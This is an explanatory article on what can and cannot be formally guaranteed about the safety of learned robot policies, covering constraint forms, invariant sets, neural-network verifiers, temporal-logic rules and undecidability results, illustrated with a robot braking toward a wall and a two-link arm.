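# Safety guarantees for learned robot policies: what can and cannot be certified for nonlinear constraints

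## What it means to guarantee that a learned robot policy is safe

A robot policy is the function that maps what a robot observes to its next action. Engineers can write this function by hand, but increasingly they train it, either by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and shifts toward those that earn more reward, or by imitating recorded demonstrations. The trained policy is usually a neural network. It may drive, fly or grasp well through thousands of trials without proof that it will never break a particular safety rule. Researchers try to supply that proof using methods from control theory, which has long been used to prove properties of machines whose equations are known, and from the formal verification of software.

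### One robot and one sentence

For a wheeled robot driving straight at a wall, the state consists of the distance d to the wall and the speed v. These two numbers, together with the robot's action, determine what happens next. The action is an acceleration u, and the brakes can slow the robot by at most b = 2 metres per second squared. The dynamics are the rule by which the state changes, so here d shrinks at the rate v, and v changes at the rate u. The policy computes u from d and v, and the dynamics then update d and v. This feedback system is called the closed loop. Safety is a property of the closed loop, not of the policy alone, because a policy that stops an empty robot in time may drive a loaded one into the wall.

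Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, write the general case in time steps. The next state is f(x, u, w), where x is the present state, u the action and w a disturbance (a worn brake, say, or a wet floor), and the safety rule takes the form c(x, u, w) ≤ 0. For the robot and the wall, c is simply −d. A guarantee is then a sentence with several parts:

> Whenever the robot starts at least 1.2 metres from the wall, moving at no more than 2 metres per second, and loses at most 10 percent of its braking force, its distance to the wall never falls below zero at any point in the next minute. This assumes the model of the robot is right.

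A safety guarantee must specify the set of starting states, the disturbance bound and the time horizon. No policy could satisfy a guarantee that covered every starting state, because a robot moving at 2 metres per second that needs a metre to stop will hit a wall half a metre away at 1.4 metres per second, even at full braking. A policy that starts braking exactly one metre from the wall can be proved safe for perfect brakes, but with brakes 10 percent weaker the robot hits the wall at about 0.6 metres per second. If the robot starts 1.2 metres away and never brakes, it is still 0.2 metres from the wall after half a second, so its policy would satisfy a guarantee with a half-second horizon.

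What a guarantee covers also depends on how the constraint is worded. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) gives a computer-checked proof that a robot among moving obstacles keeps a positive distance from them while it is driving. This property still holds if a person walks into the robot after it has stopped. To satisfy it, the robot must keep free its own braking distance, v²/2b, plus Vv/b, the distance an obstacle with top speed V can cover while the robot brakes. With V at 1 metre per second, the robot in the example needs two metres of room instead of one. The paper also proves a stronger property, which leaves the obstacle enough room to stop. The people around the robot have to decide which property is the right rule, because a proof cannot settle that.

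The last part, the model, is the one nobody can remove. Brunke and colleagues put it plainly: safety guarantees can only come from the assumptions and structure in the formal problem. If the floor is icy and the brakes lose half their force, the theorem remains true and the robot hits the wall. (A regulator who certifies a machine therefore has to judge much more than the theorem.)

### Discouraged, improbable or ruled out

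Brunke and colleagues distinguish three levels of safety constraint. "Never falls below zero" is the strictest, a hard constraint, which holds at every step. A probabilistic constraint holds with at least a stated probability. At the weakest level, the method only encourages safety, either by subtracting a penalty for violations from the reward or by keeping the expected total of a safety cost below a limit. Real systems often mix the levels, with hard limits on the motors and softer ones on where the robot may go.

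Most safe reinforcement learning uses the expected-cost budget. The standard formulation is the constrained Markov decision process, in which the policy maximises expected reward while keeping the expected sum of costs below a threshold. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) illustrates this with a plant that should not exceed a maximum temperature. Exceeding it incurs a high cost, and the method keeps the average cost over many episodes below the threshold, but the plant can still exceed the maximum temperature in individual episodes.

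This happens even when training finds the best policy, so more computing power would not fix it. Suppose, as an invented example, that the robot can approach the wall cautiously, never collide and earn a reward of 10, or approach fast, earn 12 and collide in 5 percent of runs. A collision has a cost of 1, and the expected cost may not exceed 0.01. If these are the only two ways to drive, the best policy is to drive fast in one run in five. This raises the expected reward to 10.4 and brings the expected cost to exactly 0.01, which means the robot collides in 1 percent of runs.

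Averaging over initial states weakens the guarantee further. Li, Kim and Herbert (2026) point out in *Safe Score Matching* that the constraint aggregates over initial states as well as trajectories, so a policy can satisfy it at the optimum while individual trajectories break the rule. A policy that crashes every time from one start in a hundred and never from the others has the same average as one that crashes in 1% of runs from every start. Discounting also weakens the guarantee. Many formulations multiply a cost at step k by γ to the power k, with γ a little below 1. At γ = 0.99, a collision at step 500 counts for less than 0.007, so a policy that crashes at that step in every run is still within the budget of 0.01.

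*SB-TRPO* (2025) sets the budget for average cost to zero, whereas most earlier work uses positive thresholds. If costs cannot be negative, their average is zero only when violations have probability zero, so in theory a zero budget amounts to a hard constraint. It is difficult to show that a policy meets this constraint, because a training algorithm can only estimate the average from finitely many runs, and trials without a collision can at best bound the probability of one, with some stated confidence.

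A probabilistic safety constraint can apply to each time step separately or to the whole trajectory. Brunke and colleagues use the per-step form, whereas *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) requires that the state be safe at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. If a robot is safe with probability 99.9 percent at each step and failures are independent, it has only about a 37 percent chance of staying safe for a thousand steps.

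A hard constraint in the problem statement does not guarantee that the trained network is safe. Li and colleagues replace the average cost with the cost at the worst moment of the run, so a value of zero or less means the rule held throughout. But they learn the function that estimates this worst-case cost from data, so they test the finished policy by experiment and do not prove it safe.

### Proofs, counterexamples and "unknown"

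*Formal Techniques for Verification and Testing of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan) defines verification as showing that a specification holds for all initial states and all input signals, and falsification as showing that it fails for some. To falsify a robot policy's safety guarantee, it is enough to find one start and one disturbance for which the closed loop breaks the rule. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) note in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* that the two problems differ only by a negation. Falsification is far easier, however, because the search need not be exhaustive and requires fewer assumptions about the robot and the network. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) reviews such searches for systems that are often too complex to verify formally.

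A counterexample proves that a policy is unsafe, but failing to find one does not prove that it is safe, however long the search ran. Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan note that a verifier's failure to find a proof of safety likewise does not show that the policy is unsafe.

That is why a verifier has three possible answers, true, false and unknown. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the usual definitions. A verifier is sound if the property holds whenever the answer is "true", and complete if the answer is "true" whenever the property holds. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. In practice, "unknown" tends to arise because the verifier uses conservative approximations. Suppose the robot's closest approach to the wall is 0.2 metres, but the verifier can only establish that it lies between −0.1 and 0.4. The policy is safe, but the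 approximation makes the range wide enough to include a collision, so the verifier answers "unknown". It also does so when it runs out of time. For someone approving the robot, "unknown" means "not proved", which is neither a warning nor a weak form of approval. Tighter bounds, more computing time or a smaller set of starting states may still produce a "true" or "false".

The annual contest for these programs gives some evidence of how far a "true" can be trusted. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. A correct answer earns 10 points, "unknown" earns none and a wrong answer loses 150, so one error cancels fifteen correct answers. In the main track, the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 problems, and the runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Eight of the thirteen tools appear on the list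 of incorrect results, which also counts missing counterexamples. α,β-CROWN has one entry on the list, Vibecheck has none, and Agate, an early work in progress, has 955.

Those counts may well be too low. The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they detect a false "proved" only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. Two of the benchmarks are designed to catch such errors. SoundnessBench contains deliberately hidden counterexamples, and the correct verdicts in SAT ReLU follow from logic puzzles with known solutions.

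Verifying a network's program code, including its rounding, is harder. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested several verifiers on 912 problems with known answers, allowing 900 seconds for each. Most verdicts were inconclusive (2LS answered "unknown" 894 times), and 3 percent were wrong. *No Soundness in the Real World* also criticizes the usual proofs, mainly for ignoring rounding. They apply to a network that computes with exact numbers, but a real processor rounds, and the result can depend on the order in which it adds numbers.

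### From all time to a single step

A one-minute horizon is too short for a robot that is supposed to work for years. An invariant set removes this limit. It is a part of the constraint set (the states in which the rule holds now) that the robot never leaves under a given policy. In time steps, a set S is invariant if, from every state in S and for every disturbance within the bound, the next state is also in S. A robot that starts in S is therefore still in S after one step, after two, and so on by induction for as long as the model applies. Any claim about unlimited time thus reduces to three checks, none of which requires predicting more than one step ahead: S contains all the permitted starting states, S lies inside the constraint set, and no single step leads out of S.

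In continuous time, checking whether a set is invariant requires checking only its boundary. By Nagumo's theorem, which *Characterizing Positively Invariant Sets* (2020) explains informally, a closed set is invariant in the absence of disturbances exactly when the direction of motion at each boundary point is inward or along the boundary. *Robust Safety Filter Synthesis for Quaternion Attitude Dynamics* (2025) states the version for a fixed policy with disturbances, where the condition must hold for every disturbance in the named disturbance set.

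In the example of the robot and the wall, with perfect brakes, the natural candidate for S is the set of states with room left to stop, d ≥ v²/2b. Let g = v²/2b − d, which is zero on the boundary and negative inside. Its rate of change is v(u + b)/b. While the robot moves toward the wall, this is zero or less only if u = −b, so the policy must brake with full force on the boundary. If it does, the robot never hits the wall. If the network returns −1.99 there instead of −2, the condition fails and S is not invariant under that policy, although a slightly smaller set, defined with b = 1.99, may be. The original S is still control-invariant, meaning that some admissible policy can keep the robot in it.

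The robot is still inside the constraint set when it is half a metre from the wall and moving toward it at 2 metres per second, but it is outside S because it can no longer avoid the crash.

Two difficulties remain, since S contains infinitely many states and someone has to propose S. Verifiers can check infinitely many states, at least for small systems. The competition that Ladner and colleagues describe includes a benchmark, cersyve, with nine control tasks of two to six state dimensions. For each task, the verifier must determine whether a learned certificate, a network that marks out the safe set, passes both the constraint check and the invariance check everywhere in a bounded region. The benchmark's designers combined the dynamics, the constraint and the policy into a single network so that a standard verifier could process the problem.

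### Why networks are hard to inspect, and what "nonlinear" refers to

A person can find the threshold in a hand-written braking rule and check it, but a trained network has no single line that contains its rule. Its most common building block, the ReLU neuron, passes a number on if it is positive and returns zero otherwise, so the network follows one affine formula (linear plus a constant) until a neuron switches on or off, and then follows a different one. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks in the ACAS Xu benchmark have 300 such neurons each, which allows 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns in principle, though most of them can never occur because the networks have only five inputs. Even so, the original attempts to verify these small networks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. Manganaris and colleagues add that learned policies generalise poorly outside their training data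 and are vulnerable to adversarial inputs, which are small changes chosen to mislead them. Good behaviour in one state is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour in nearby states.

A neural policy is thus nonlinear almost by definition, but a safety problem can also be nonlinear because of its dynamics or its constraint. Once the wheeled robot can steer, its dynamics are nonlinear because its position changes at a rate that involves the sine and cosine of its heading. Replacing the wall with a round pillar makes the constraint nonlinear too, because the edge of the forbidden region is now a circle. A guarantee's scope depends on which of these three nonlinearities the method can handle and how it treats the others. For example, one competition benchmark for a flying robot replaces the true equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to imitate them. The verifier then has to handle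 only one kind of nonlinearity, but its proof applies to the network's approximation of the dynamics rather than to the true equations.

The largest safe set can have a curved boundary even when the dynamics and the constraint are linear. The robot facing the wall has linear dynamics and the constraint d ≥ 0, yet the boundary of its largest safe set is the parabola d = v²/2b. The boundary is curved because braking is limited and affects distance only through speed. For speeds up to 2 metres per second, the best safe set with a single straight boundary is d ≥ v, with distance in metres and speed in metres per second. At top speed, it requires two metres of room when one would be enough.

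## Writing the constraint down and sorting it by difficulty

Safety rules for robots start out as sentences: stay out of the marked zone, don't press hard on anyone, don't spill. Before anyone can prove that a policy obeys such a rule, somebody has to turn it into a function of the robot's state and action, with a threshold. The form of that function largely decides which methods can deliver a proof. It helps to ask five questions, in this order:

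1. Does the rule limit the action or the state?
2. Is its boundary flat, convex or non-convex?
3. What is its relative degree, the number of times the constrained quantity must be differentiated in time before the action appears?
4. Does it concern single moments or a sequence of events?
5. Can the robot compute it from what it measures?

### Actions, states and the shape of the boundary

Limits on the action are the easiest to guarantee. The Franka Research 3, a research arm with seven joints, has a torque limit of 87 newton-metres at each of its first four joints and 12 at the other three, according to Franka Robotics' *Control Interface Specification and Robot Limits*. An engineer can clip the network's output to these limits, and proving that the clipped output stays within them requires no model of the arm.

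A policy can influence the state only through the dynamics, so limits on the state are harder than limits on the action. Which kind a rule is can depend on what the policy outputs. A speed limit is a limit on the action if the policy outputs joint speeds and a trusted controller carries them out exactly, but it is a limit on the state if the policy outputs torques. The Franka arm also limits the rate of change of torque to 1,000 newton-metres per second. Whether an action meets that limit depends on the previous action, so the previous torque has to become part of the state.

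Joint position limits have flat boundaries, because each angle must lie between two numbers. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A round work area that the robot must not leave is convex, but the space around a round pillar that it must avoid is not, since the line between two permitted points may run through the pillar. If the corners of a box lie in a convex set, so does the whole box, so a proof can cover the infinitely many states in the box by checking only its corners. This doesn't work for a non-convex set, which might not contain the middle of the box even if it contains every corner.

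Even a flat wall causes this trouble for arms. Forward kinematics, the function that gives the position of each part of the arm from its joint angles, involves sines and cosines. For an arm with two half-metre links, the hand's distance from the base towards the wall is x = 0.5 cos q₁ + 0.5 cos(q₁ + q₂) metres. Suppose x may not exceed 0.8. With the elbow straight (q₂ = 0), the arm is safe at q₁ = 60° and at −60°, where x is 0.5, but halfway between them, at q₁ = 0°, x is 1 and the hand is through the wall. Self-collision is worse, because the rule applies to the smallest of many distances between links, and each distance is a nonlinear function of the angles.

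### Relative degree

*Learning to Provably Satisfy High Relative Degree Constraints for Black-Box Systems* (Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr, 2024) defines the relative degree of a constrained quantity y as the smallest p for which the p-th time derivative of y depends on the action in every state. For the robot driving at a wall, the distance d changes at the rate −v, which does not depend directly on the acceleration u. Differentiating again gives −u, so the relative degree is 2. Bouvier and colleagues call the derivatives that the action cannot change directly "generalized inertia", which the policy has to dissipate before the robot reaches the boundary.

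For an arm whose policy outputs torques, common rules sort as follows:

| Rule | Boundary in joint angles and speeds | Relative degree | Computable from joint sensors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torque limit | flat (limits the action) | 0 | yes |
| Joint speed limit | flat | 1 | yes |
| Joint position limit | flat | 2 | yes |
| Hand outside a keep-out zone | usually non-convex | 2 | yes, if the zone is fixed |
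| No self-collision | usually non-convex | 2 | yes |
| Cup tilted by less than 20° | curved | 2 | yes, if the grip does not slip |
| Limit on contact force | depends on the surface | 0 or 2 | only as an estimate |

The entry for contact force depends on how the engineer models the contact. A padded surface acts like a spring, so the force grows with how far the hand has pressed in, and limiting the force means limiting a position. Against a rigid surface, the torque determines the force directly.

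The definition's "in every state" condition can fail. When the two-link arm points straight at the wall, turning either joint moves the hand sideways, and the torques do not appear in the second derivative of x. The distance to the wall therefore has no well-defined relative degree in any region that includes this pose. Fast control loops don't remove the effect of inertia. Over one millisecond, an extra acceleration of 10 radians per second squared shifts a joint by only five millionths of a radian.

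### States that satisfy the rule and are already lost

The robot facing the wall has a flat constraint, d ≥ 0, which does not depend on its speed, but its stopping distance does. Braking at rate a from speed v takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, so the robot can keep satisfying the constraint only if it starts on or above the stopping curve d = v²/(2a). If it brakes at 2 metres per second squared, it needs 1 metre to stop from 2 metres per second and 2.25 metres from 3 metres per second. If it has less room than that, it may still satisfy the constraint now, but no policy can prevent it from violating the constraint later.

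These two sets have no standard names. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) uses "safe" for the constraint set and "feasible" for the states from which a given policy keeps the constraint forever. *Viability-Preserving Passive Torque Control* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses "feasible" for the constraint set and "viable" for the states from which some sequence of permitted accelerations keeps the constraint. A reader who applies the first paper's meaning of "feasible" to the second will mistake some states where violation is unavoidable for states where the constraint can be kept.

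Hao and colleagues used the braking problem to compare five training methods. They found the true boundary by simulating full braking from a dense grid of states, then ran each trained policy from the same 15 starts. Policies from three of the methods violated the stopping condition from at least one start. Their own method and one older method had no violations, though the older one's average cost was 39 percent above the optimum. Fifteen starts cannot prove a policy safe, but the violations show that training with a safety cost does not reliably teach a policy where the boundary lies, even with two state variables and linear dynamics.

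The Franka arm's specification uses the same curve. A joint's permitted speed toward its stop is √(2 × deceleration × distance to the stop), minus a fixed offset and capped at the joint's top speed. For joint 1, with a deceleration of 6 radians per second squared and an offset of 0.66 radians per second, the permitted speed starts to fall about 0.9 radians before the stop and reaches zero about two degrees before it.

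For joint 5, however, the curve assumes a deceleration of 17 rad/s², while the specification limits commanded accelerations to 10 rad/s². When joint 5 is one radian from the stop and moving toward it at 5.2 radians per second, it is within its position and speed limits, but it needs 1.35 radians to stop at the permitted deceleration. Although each limit looks reasonable, together they allow this lost state, in which whatever the policy commands next will break a limit and the controller will abort the motion.

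The deceleration is itself a modelling assumption. *VRA* (2026) points out that the acceleration a joint can reach depends on the voltage available to its motor, but that robot-level controllers usually assume a fixed torque limit instead. Braking force also takes time to build up. *Learning Robot Trajectories subject to Kinematic Joint Constraints* (2020) calculates how hard a joint can accelerate now and still stop later within limits on acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. If the wheeled robot's deceleration can grow by only 10 metres per second cubed, it takes 0.2 seconds to reach full braking, and the stopping distance from 2 metres per second rises from 1 metre to about 1.2. The state must now include acceleration, and with jerk as the action the relative degree is 3.

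No simple formula gives the boundary for self-collision. Zhang and colleagues count a state as viable if the arm can brake every joint at full strength and come to rest without touching itself. This test is cautious because it rejects states from which the arm could swerve clear but not stop in time. They labelled 3 million simulated states and trained a classifier on them, which was right on 99.27 percent of test states. The classifier is useful for control, but its errors mean it can't prove that a state is viable. They also chose the decision threshold to recognise more of the viable states, which tends to let more non-viable ones through.

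*VBOC* (2023) proves that if an arm is strong enough to hold itself up in every pose, slowing down from a viable state always gives another viable state. Replaying the safe motion at a fraction of its speed takes the arm through the same positions and keeps the torques within their limits.

The boundary of a safety constraint doesn't have to be curved, either. In a standard simplified model of balance, the robot is a point mass at constant height h over a foot that does not step. It can avoid falling forward only if x + v√(h/g) stays behind the front edge of the foot, where x is the position of the mass, v its forward speed and g the acceleration of gravity. This condition is linear in x and v, so its boundary is flat. But it depends on speed as well as position, so a robot whose mass is 0.9 metres high and still 10 centimetres behind the edge cannot avoid falling forward if it is moving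 at half a metre per second.

### Rules about sequences

A program can check the rule "Reach into the drawer only when it is fully open" moment by moment, even though it looks like a rule about order, because it only requires that the hand never be reaching in while the drawer is not fully open. Checking "After touching raw meat, keep away from clean dishes until someone has sanitised the gripper" requires memory, because the same pose is allowed before the robot touches the meat and forbidden afterwards.

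Temporal logic expresses such rules with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) provides ten rule templates for kitchen robots, which draw on a US workplace safety manual and the US food code. One requires that whenever the robot has grasped an object, the grasp remain stable until release. A program translates each template into a small automaton, which for this rule has three states: waiting, holding and violated. If an engineer adds the automaton's state to the robot's, the rule about a sequence becomes a rule that the automaton must not be in the "violated" state at any moment. However, the combined state changes abruptly as well as continuously, which many proof methods for smooth dynamics cannot handle. Huang and colleagues used the templates to monitor seven large pretrained robot policies in simulation. Runs that completed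 the task still contained violations, and policies with higher success rates were not necessarily safer.

"Every released object eventually comes to rest" is a different sort of requirement. However long the object has been rolling, it may still stop, so no single moment breaks the rule and no invariant set can prove it. A deadline fixes that. Signal temporal logic attaches a time interval to each operator and builds its basic statements by comparing a measured quantity with a threshold. Take the rule that for one minute, whenever a person is within 1 metre, the robot must slow to 0.25 metres per second at some point in the next two seconds. With p for the person's distance and v for the robot's speed, its robustness value is

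> ρ = min over t in [0, 60] of max( p(t) − 1, max over s in [t, t + 2] of (0.25 − v(s)) )

"Always" becomes a minimum over time, while "eventually" and "or" become maxima. A positive ρ means that the run obeyed the rule, and a negative ρ means that it broke it. Suppose the person is 0.7 metres away at some moment and the robot's lowest speed in the next two seconds is 0.15 metres per second. The two terms are −0.3 and 0.1, so that moment contributes the larger, 0.1. The size of ρ depends on the choice of units, because it mixes metres with metres per second. Measuring speed in centimetres per second would turn the 0.1 into 10, even if the robot moved in exactly the same way. ρ also describes only one run, so a proof needs a lower bound on ρ over every run the guarantee covers.

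### Rules the robot cannot compute

According to Franka Robotics' *Datasheet Franka Research 3* (2026), the Franka arm monitors joint position, speed and torque, and the position and force of the hand in space. A program can use these signals to check every joint limit and, through forward kinematics, to compute the distances between links. Measuring the distance to a person requires an additional sensor, such as a camera. If that sensor can be wrong by up to 3 centimetres, the engineer has to enforce a distance 3 centimetres larger than the rule requires, and the proof must also assume that the error never exceeds 3 centimetres.

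Other rules have no formula. For cutting with a knife, *Embodiment Meets Environment* (2026) lists joint limits, a minimum distance of 0.05 between the robot's own links, and a minimum distance of 0.1 between robot and human, each of which is a function with a threshold. *ResponsibleRobotBench* (2025) contains vaguer instructions, such as keeping the knife "not too close to the human hand". A distance captures part of that instruction, but handling a knife considerately also means offering the handle first, not waving the blade about while someone is talking, and many other things that nobody has listed.

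Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, explain why the usual mathematics is hard to apply to such rules. Physical safety means avoiding a set of physical states, and decades of control theory start from that definition. Semantic safety, as they call it, depends on what objects are and what people do with them. Examples include not handing an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old and not leaving a blanket on a space heater. They consider it infeasible to list all such constraints, and they leave open whether one set of methods can eventually cover both kinds of safety.

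Often the difficulty is knowing when a rule applies. *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (2026) gives the example of carrying a liquid near electronics. Once the robot has identified the cup as full and the box as a computer, a simple distance constraint would be enough. In *From Words to Safety* (2025), rules for a mobile robot include "move slowly near the bed", which becomes a distance-dependent speed limit once the system has found the bed. A safety filter that used only geometry rarely respected such rules.

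Researchers now use large models to specify constraints. In *Beyond the End-Effector* (2026), a language model turns risks such as spilling into two kinds of constraint, a cone that limits an object's tilt and a region that limits its position. Even if an engineer proves that a cup never leaves its cone, the coffee can still spill when the arm accelerates sharply, because the proof covers only tilt. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) uses a vision-language model instead of a formula. The model takes a short series of images and returns −1 if the robot touched, tilted or toppled an object it should avoid, and 1 otherwise. The constraint set is whatever the model labels as safe, so any labeling errors become part of the constraint.

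### Rewriting the constraint, and the price

A constraint in an awkward form can often be exchanged for an easier one. For the two-link arm, the engineer can add the hand's coordinates to the state. "Hand behind the wall" then becomes the affine constraint x ≤ 0.8, and researchers have trained an arm policy under an affine constraint this way. However, the nonlinearity is now in the dynamics, because the rate at which x changes depends on sines of the joint angles. The larger state space also contains impossible states, in which the hand's coordinates don't match the joint angles. A proof must either cover these states, which makes it harder than necessary, or exclude them by describing the curved surface on which the real states lie.

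Adding speed to the constraint lowers its relative degree. The action appears in the first derivative of v²/(2a) − d, but only in the second derivative of d alone. High-order barrier functions do something similar systematically. The difficulty is finding the right function of speed, which for the wall is the stopping curve.

Flat approximations replace the curve with straight pieces. For the wall and speeds up to 2 metres per second, the single boundary d ≥ v requires 2 metres of room at top speed. Using two pieces, d ≥ v/2 and d ≥ v − 0.5, cuts this to 1.5 metres, and n well-chosen pieces require 1 + 1/n metres. The single line is far more wasteful at low speed, requiring eight times the true stopping distance at half a metre per second. The robot must also be able to stay inside the set bounded by the pieces. The line d = v/2 on its own lies on the safe side of the stopping curve for all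 these speeds, but a robot on it at 1.8 metres per second crosses it even under full braking. The robot won't hit the wall, but the set is not invariant, so the proof fails.

Franka Robotics suggests a similar simplification, a rectangle of positions and speeds for each joint. For joint 1, the rectangle reduces the range by 19 percent and the top speed by 24 percent. Its corner still lies slightly outside the curve, because the rectangle permits 2 radians per second there and the published formula permits only 1.92. A planner that respects the rectangle's position limit never reaches the corner, since the joint must have zero speed when it arrives at that limit.

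Smooth stand-ins deal with "and" and "or". Several constraints hold together when the smallest of their margins is positive, but a minimum has kinks where one constraint takes over from another, and many methods need derivatives. Mehdifar, Bechlioulis and Dimarogonas (2025), in *Robust Closed-Form Control for MIMO Nonlinear Systems*, replace the minimum of m margins ψ₁, …, ψₘ with

> α = −(1/ν) ln( e^(−νψ₁) + … + e^(−νψₘ) )

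α lies below the true minimum by at most ln(m)/ν, so a positive α guarantees that every constraint holds. But it also rules out some safe positions. With 20 pairs of links and ν = 100 per metre, the arm may have to keep up to 3 centimetres of extra clearance. With ν = 10, this rises to 30 centimetres, and the permitted set may be empty. A larger ν reduces the extra clearance but makes the function bend more sharply.

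For "or", smoothing errs in the opposite, unsafe direction. A robot is outside a square if it is beyond at least one of the four sides, so the constraint uses the maximum of the four signed distances, and the smooth formula overestimates that maximum. With ν = 10 per metre, a point almost 7 centimetres inside both sides at a corner of a one-metre square counts as outside. Subtracting ln(4)/ν from the smooth value restores the guarantee. Smoothing can also change values that should be zero. Hao and colleagues' smoothed measure of violation is slightly positive even in states that satisfy every constraint, so in practice they have to use a small positive threshold to mark out the feasible set.

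### A valid proof of the wrong rule

None of these techniques helps if the formula does not mean what its author intended. Manganaris and colleagues give the example of an office robot that must never be in the conference room while it is occupied. They print the rule as □C_busy ⇒ ¬C, where □ means "always", C_busy means the room is occupied and C means the robot is in it. By the usual convention, □ applies only to what immediately follows it, so a program would interpret the formula as "if the room is always occupied, the robot is not in it now". A robot that starts in the corridor and enters the room during a meeting a minute later satisfies this formula. The intended rule is □(C_busy ⇒ ¬C). A verifier could correctly prove that a policy satisfies the printed formula, but this would not guarantee that the robot stays out of the room while it is occupied.

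Other mistakes have the same effect. If someone joins the conditions for the four sides of the square with "and", no position satisfies the rule, and a check of the form "every permitted state is safe" succeeds because there are no permitted states. If the formula measures the distance from a person to the robot's hand, the proof can hold even when the robot's elbow hits them. Manganaris and colleagues also mention the rule "always periodically return to the charging station", which a robot with no other goal satisfies best by never leaving the station. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) notes that the tool has no safeguard against a user misunderstanding a property.

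People are poor at catching these errors by reading. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people whether formulas in signal temporal logic would ensure that a team won a simple game of capture the flag. Each person judged 30 cases with three possible answers, and on average they were right 45 percent of the time. They did well on correct formulas but were wrong more often than right on formulas that allowed the team to lose, which are the ones a safety reviewer most needs to catch. Their confidence was almost the same whether they were right or wrong, and translating the symbols into English or a decision tree made no significant difference. Familiarity with formal methods helped somewhat. Reviewers may do better with examples. A program can search for runs that satisfy the formula, and people can then look for one they would never have allowed.

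## Checking whether a proof is possible at all

Even when a rule is written correctly, it may be impossible to prove that the robot obeys it. Programs cannot answer some questions for every robot, and can answer others only slowly. Test data, noise and the policy itself impose further limits. An engineer who knows these limits can often get a proof by changing the question slightly.

### Unlimited time

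A question is undecidable if no program can answer it correctly for every case in finite time. The classic example is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever stop. Predicting a robot's behavior can be just as hard. A ReLU policy follows one affine formula in each region of the state space, so if the dynamics are affine, the closed loop applies a piecewise affine map at every step. *Computability with low-dimensional dynamical systems* (Koiran, Cosnard and Garzon, 1994) shows that such maps can carry out any computation with only two state variables.

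In *The stability of saturated linear dynamical systems is undecidable*, Blondel, Bournez and colleagues represent a Turing machine, the standard model of a computer, as a moving point. The machine reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. The symbols from the reading position rightwards become the digits of one coordinate, and those to its left become the digits of the other. With five symbols, the digits are 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. If the first coordinate is 0.202 and the machine moves one place to the right, that coordinate becomes 10 × 0.202 − 2 = 0.02, while the second is divided by ten and gains a new first digit. Both operations are affine. Which operation applies depends only on the first digit of each coordinate and the machine's internal state, which is also stored in the first coordinate. The machine halts exactly when the point enters a certain region. If the point is a robot's position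 and that region is a wall, deciding whether the robot ever hits the wall means deciding whether the machine halts.

The continuity of a ReLU network doesn't help, because the even digits leave gaps between the regions, and Blondel and colleagues fill these gaps to make the whole map continuous. They also consider whether every trajectory converges to a target point. For continuous piecewise affine maps, this is decidable with one state variable and undecidable with three. They left the case of two open.

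*The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) shows that reachability can be undecidable even when the dynamics simply copy the network's output into the next state. The state consists of a program's current line number and two counters. At each step, the network executes one line of the program (add one, subtract one, or jump if a counter is zero). Six hidden layers, integer weights and a single starting state are enough to make the problem undecidable.

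From a single starting state, a long enough exact simulation finds any violation, so the difficulty lies in confirming safety. Some safe closed loops of this kind have no invariant set made of finitely many flat-sided pieces. If they all had one, a program could try every such set in turn while simulating the robot alongside. One of the two searches would always finish, so the program would decide whether any such loop is safe, and that question is undecidable.

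However, these constructions need either infinitely many exact digits or counters that grow without limit, and no robot has either. *Perturbed Turing Machines and Hybrid Systems* (Asarin and Bouajjani, 2001) studies the effect of tiny disturbances to the state. It belongs to one of several lines of work in which allowing small errors makes such questions easier to compute.

Engineers can work around undecidability in two practical ways. With a fixed time horizon and piecewise affine dynamics, k steps of the closed loop are equivalent to one longer ReLU network, which a program can check completely. With an unlimited horizon, the engineer can propose an invariant set and use the program only to check it. Even when a problem is undecidable, a program may still be able to confirm every case where the property holds. For linear systems that clip each state variable to the range from −1 to 1,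 Blondel and colleagues give a program that confirms every stable system but runs forever on unstable ones. It first checks that the system would be stable without clipping, then computes where the whole box of states goes after one step, two steps and so on, until the image lies strictly inside the box.

### Curved constraints and exact answers

The rule that a robot must stay outside a round pillar is a polynomial inequality, (x − a)² + (y − b)² ≥ r². Alfred Tarski proved that a program can decide whether any statement built from addition, multiplication and comparison of real numbers is true, including statements with "for all" and "there exists". But the general method's running time can grow doubly exponentially, even for linear statements (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, *δ-Decidability over the Reals*, 2012).

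Adding the sine function makes the general problem undecidable. Since sin(πx) is zero exactly when x is a whole number, a statement with sines can restrict its variables to whole numbers. The general problem then includes deciding whether a polynomial equation has a whole-number solution, and no program can do that for every equation.

The undecidability proof does not carry over directly to robot arms, because it needs variables that range over all whole numbers, and joint angles have limits. Gao and colleagues left open whether statements with sines are still undecidable when every variable has a bounded range, though they thought it plausible. Engineers can also often remove the sines. If an angle q appears only as sin q and cos q, replacing these with new variables s and c, where s² + c² = 1, turns the formula into a polynomial. This works for the position of an arm with rotating joints.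 It fails if the policy network takes q itself as an input, but the network can be given s and c instead.

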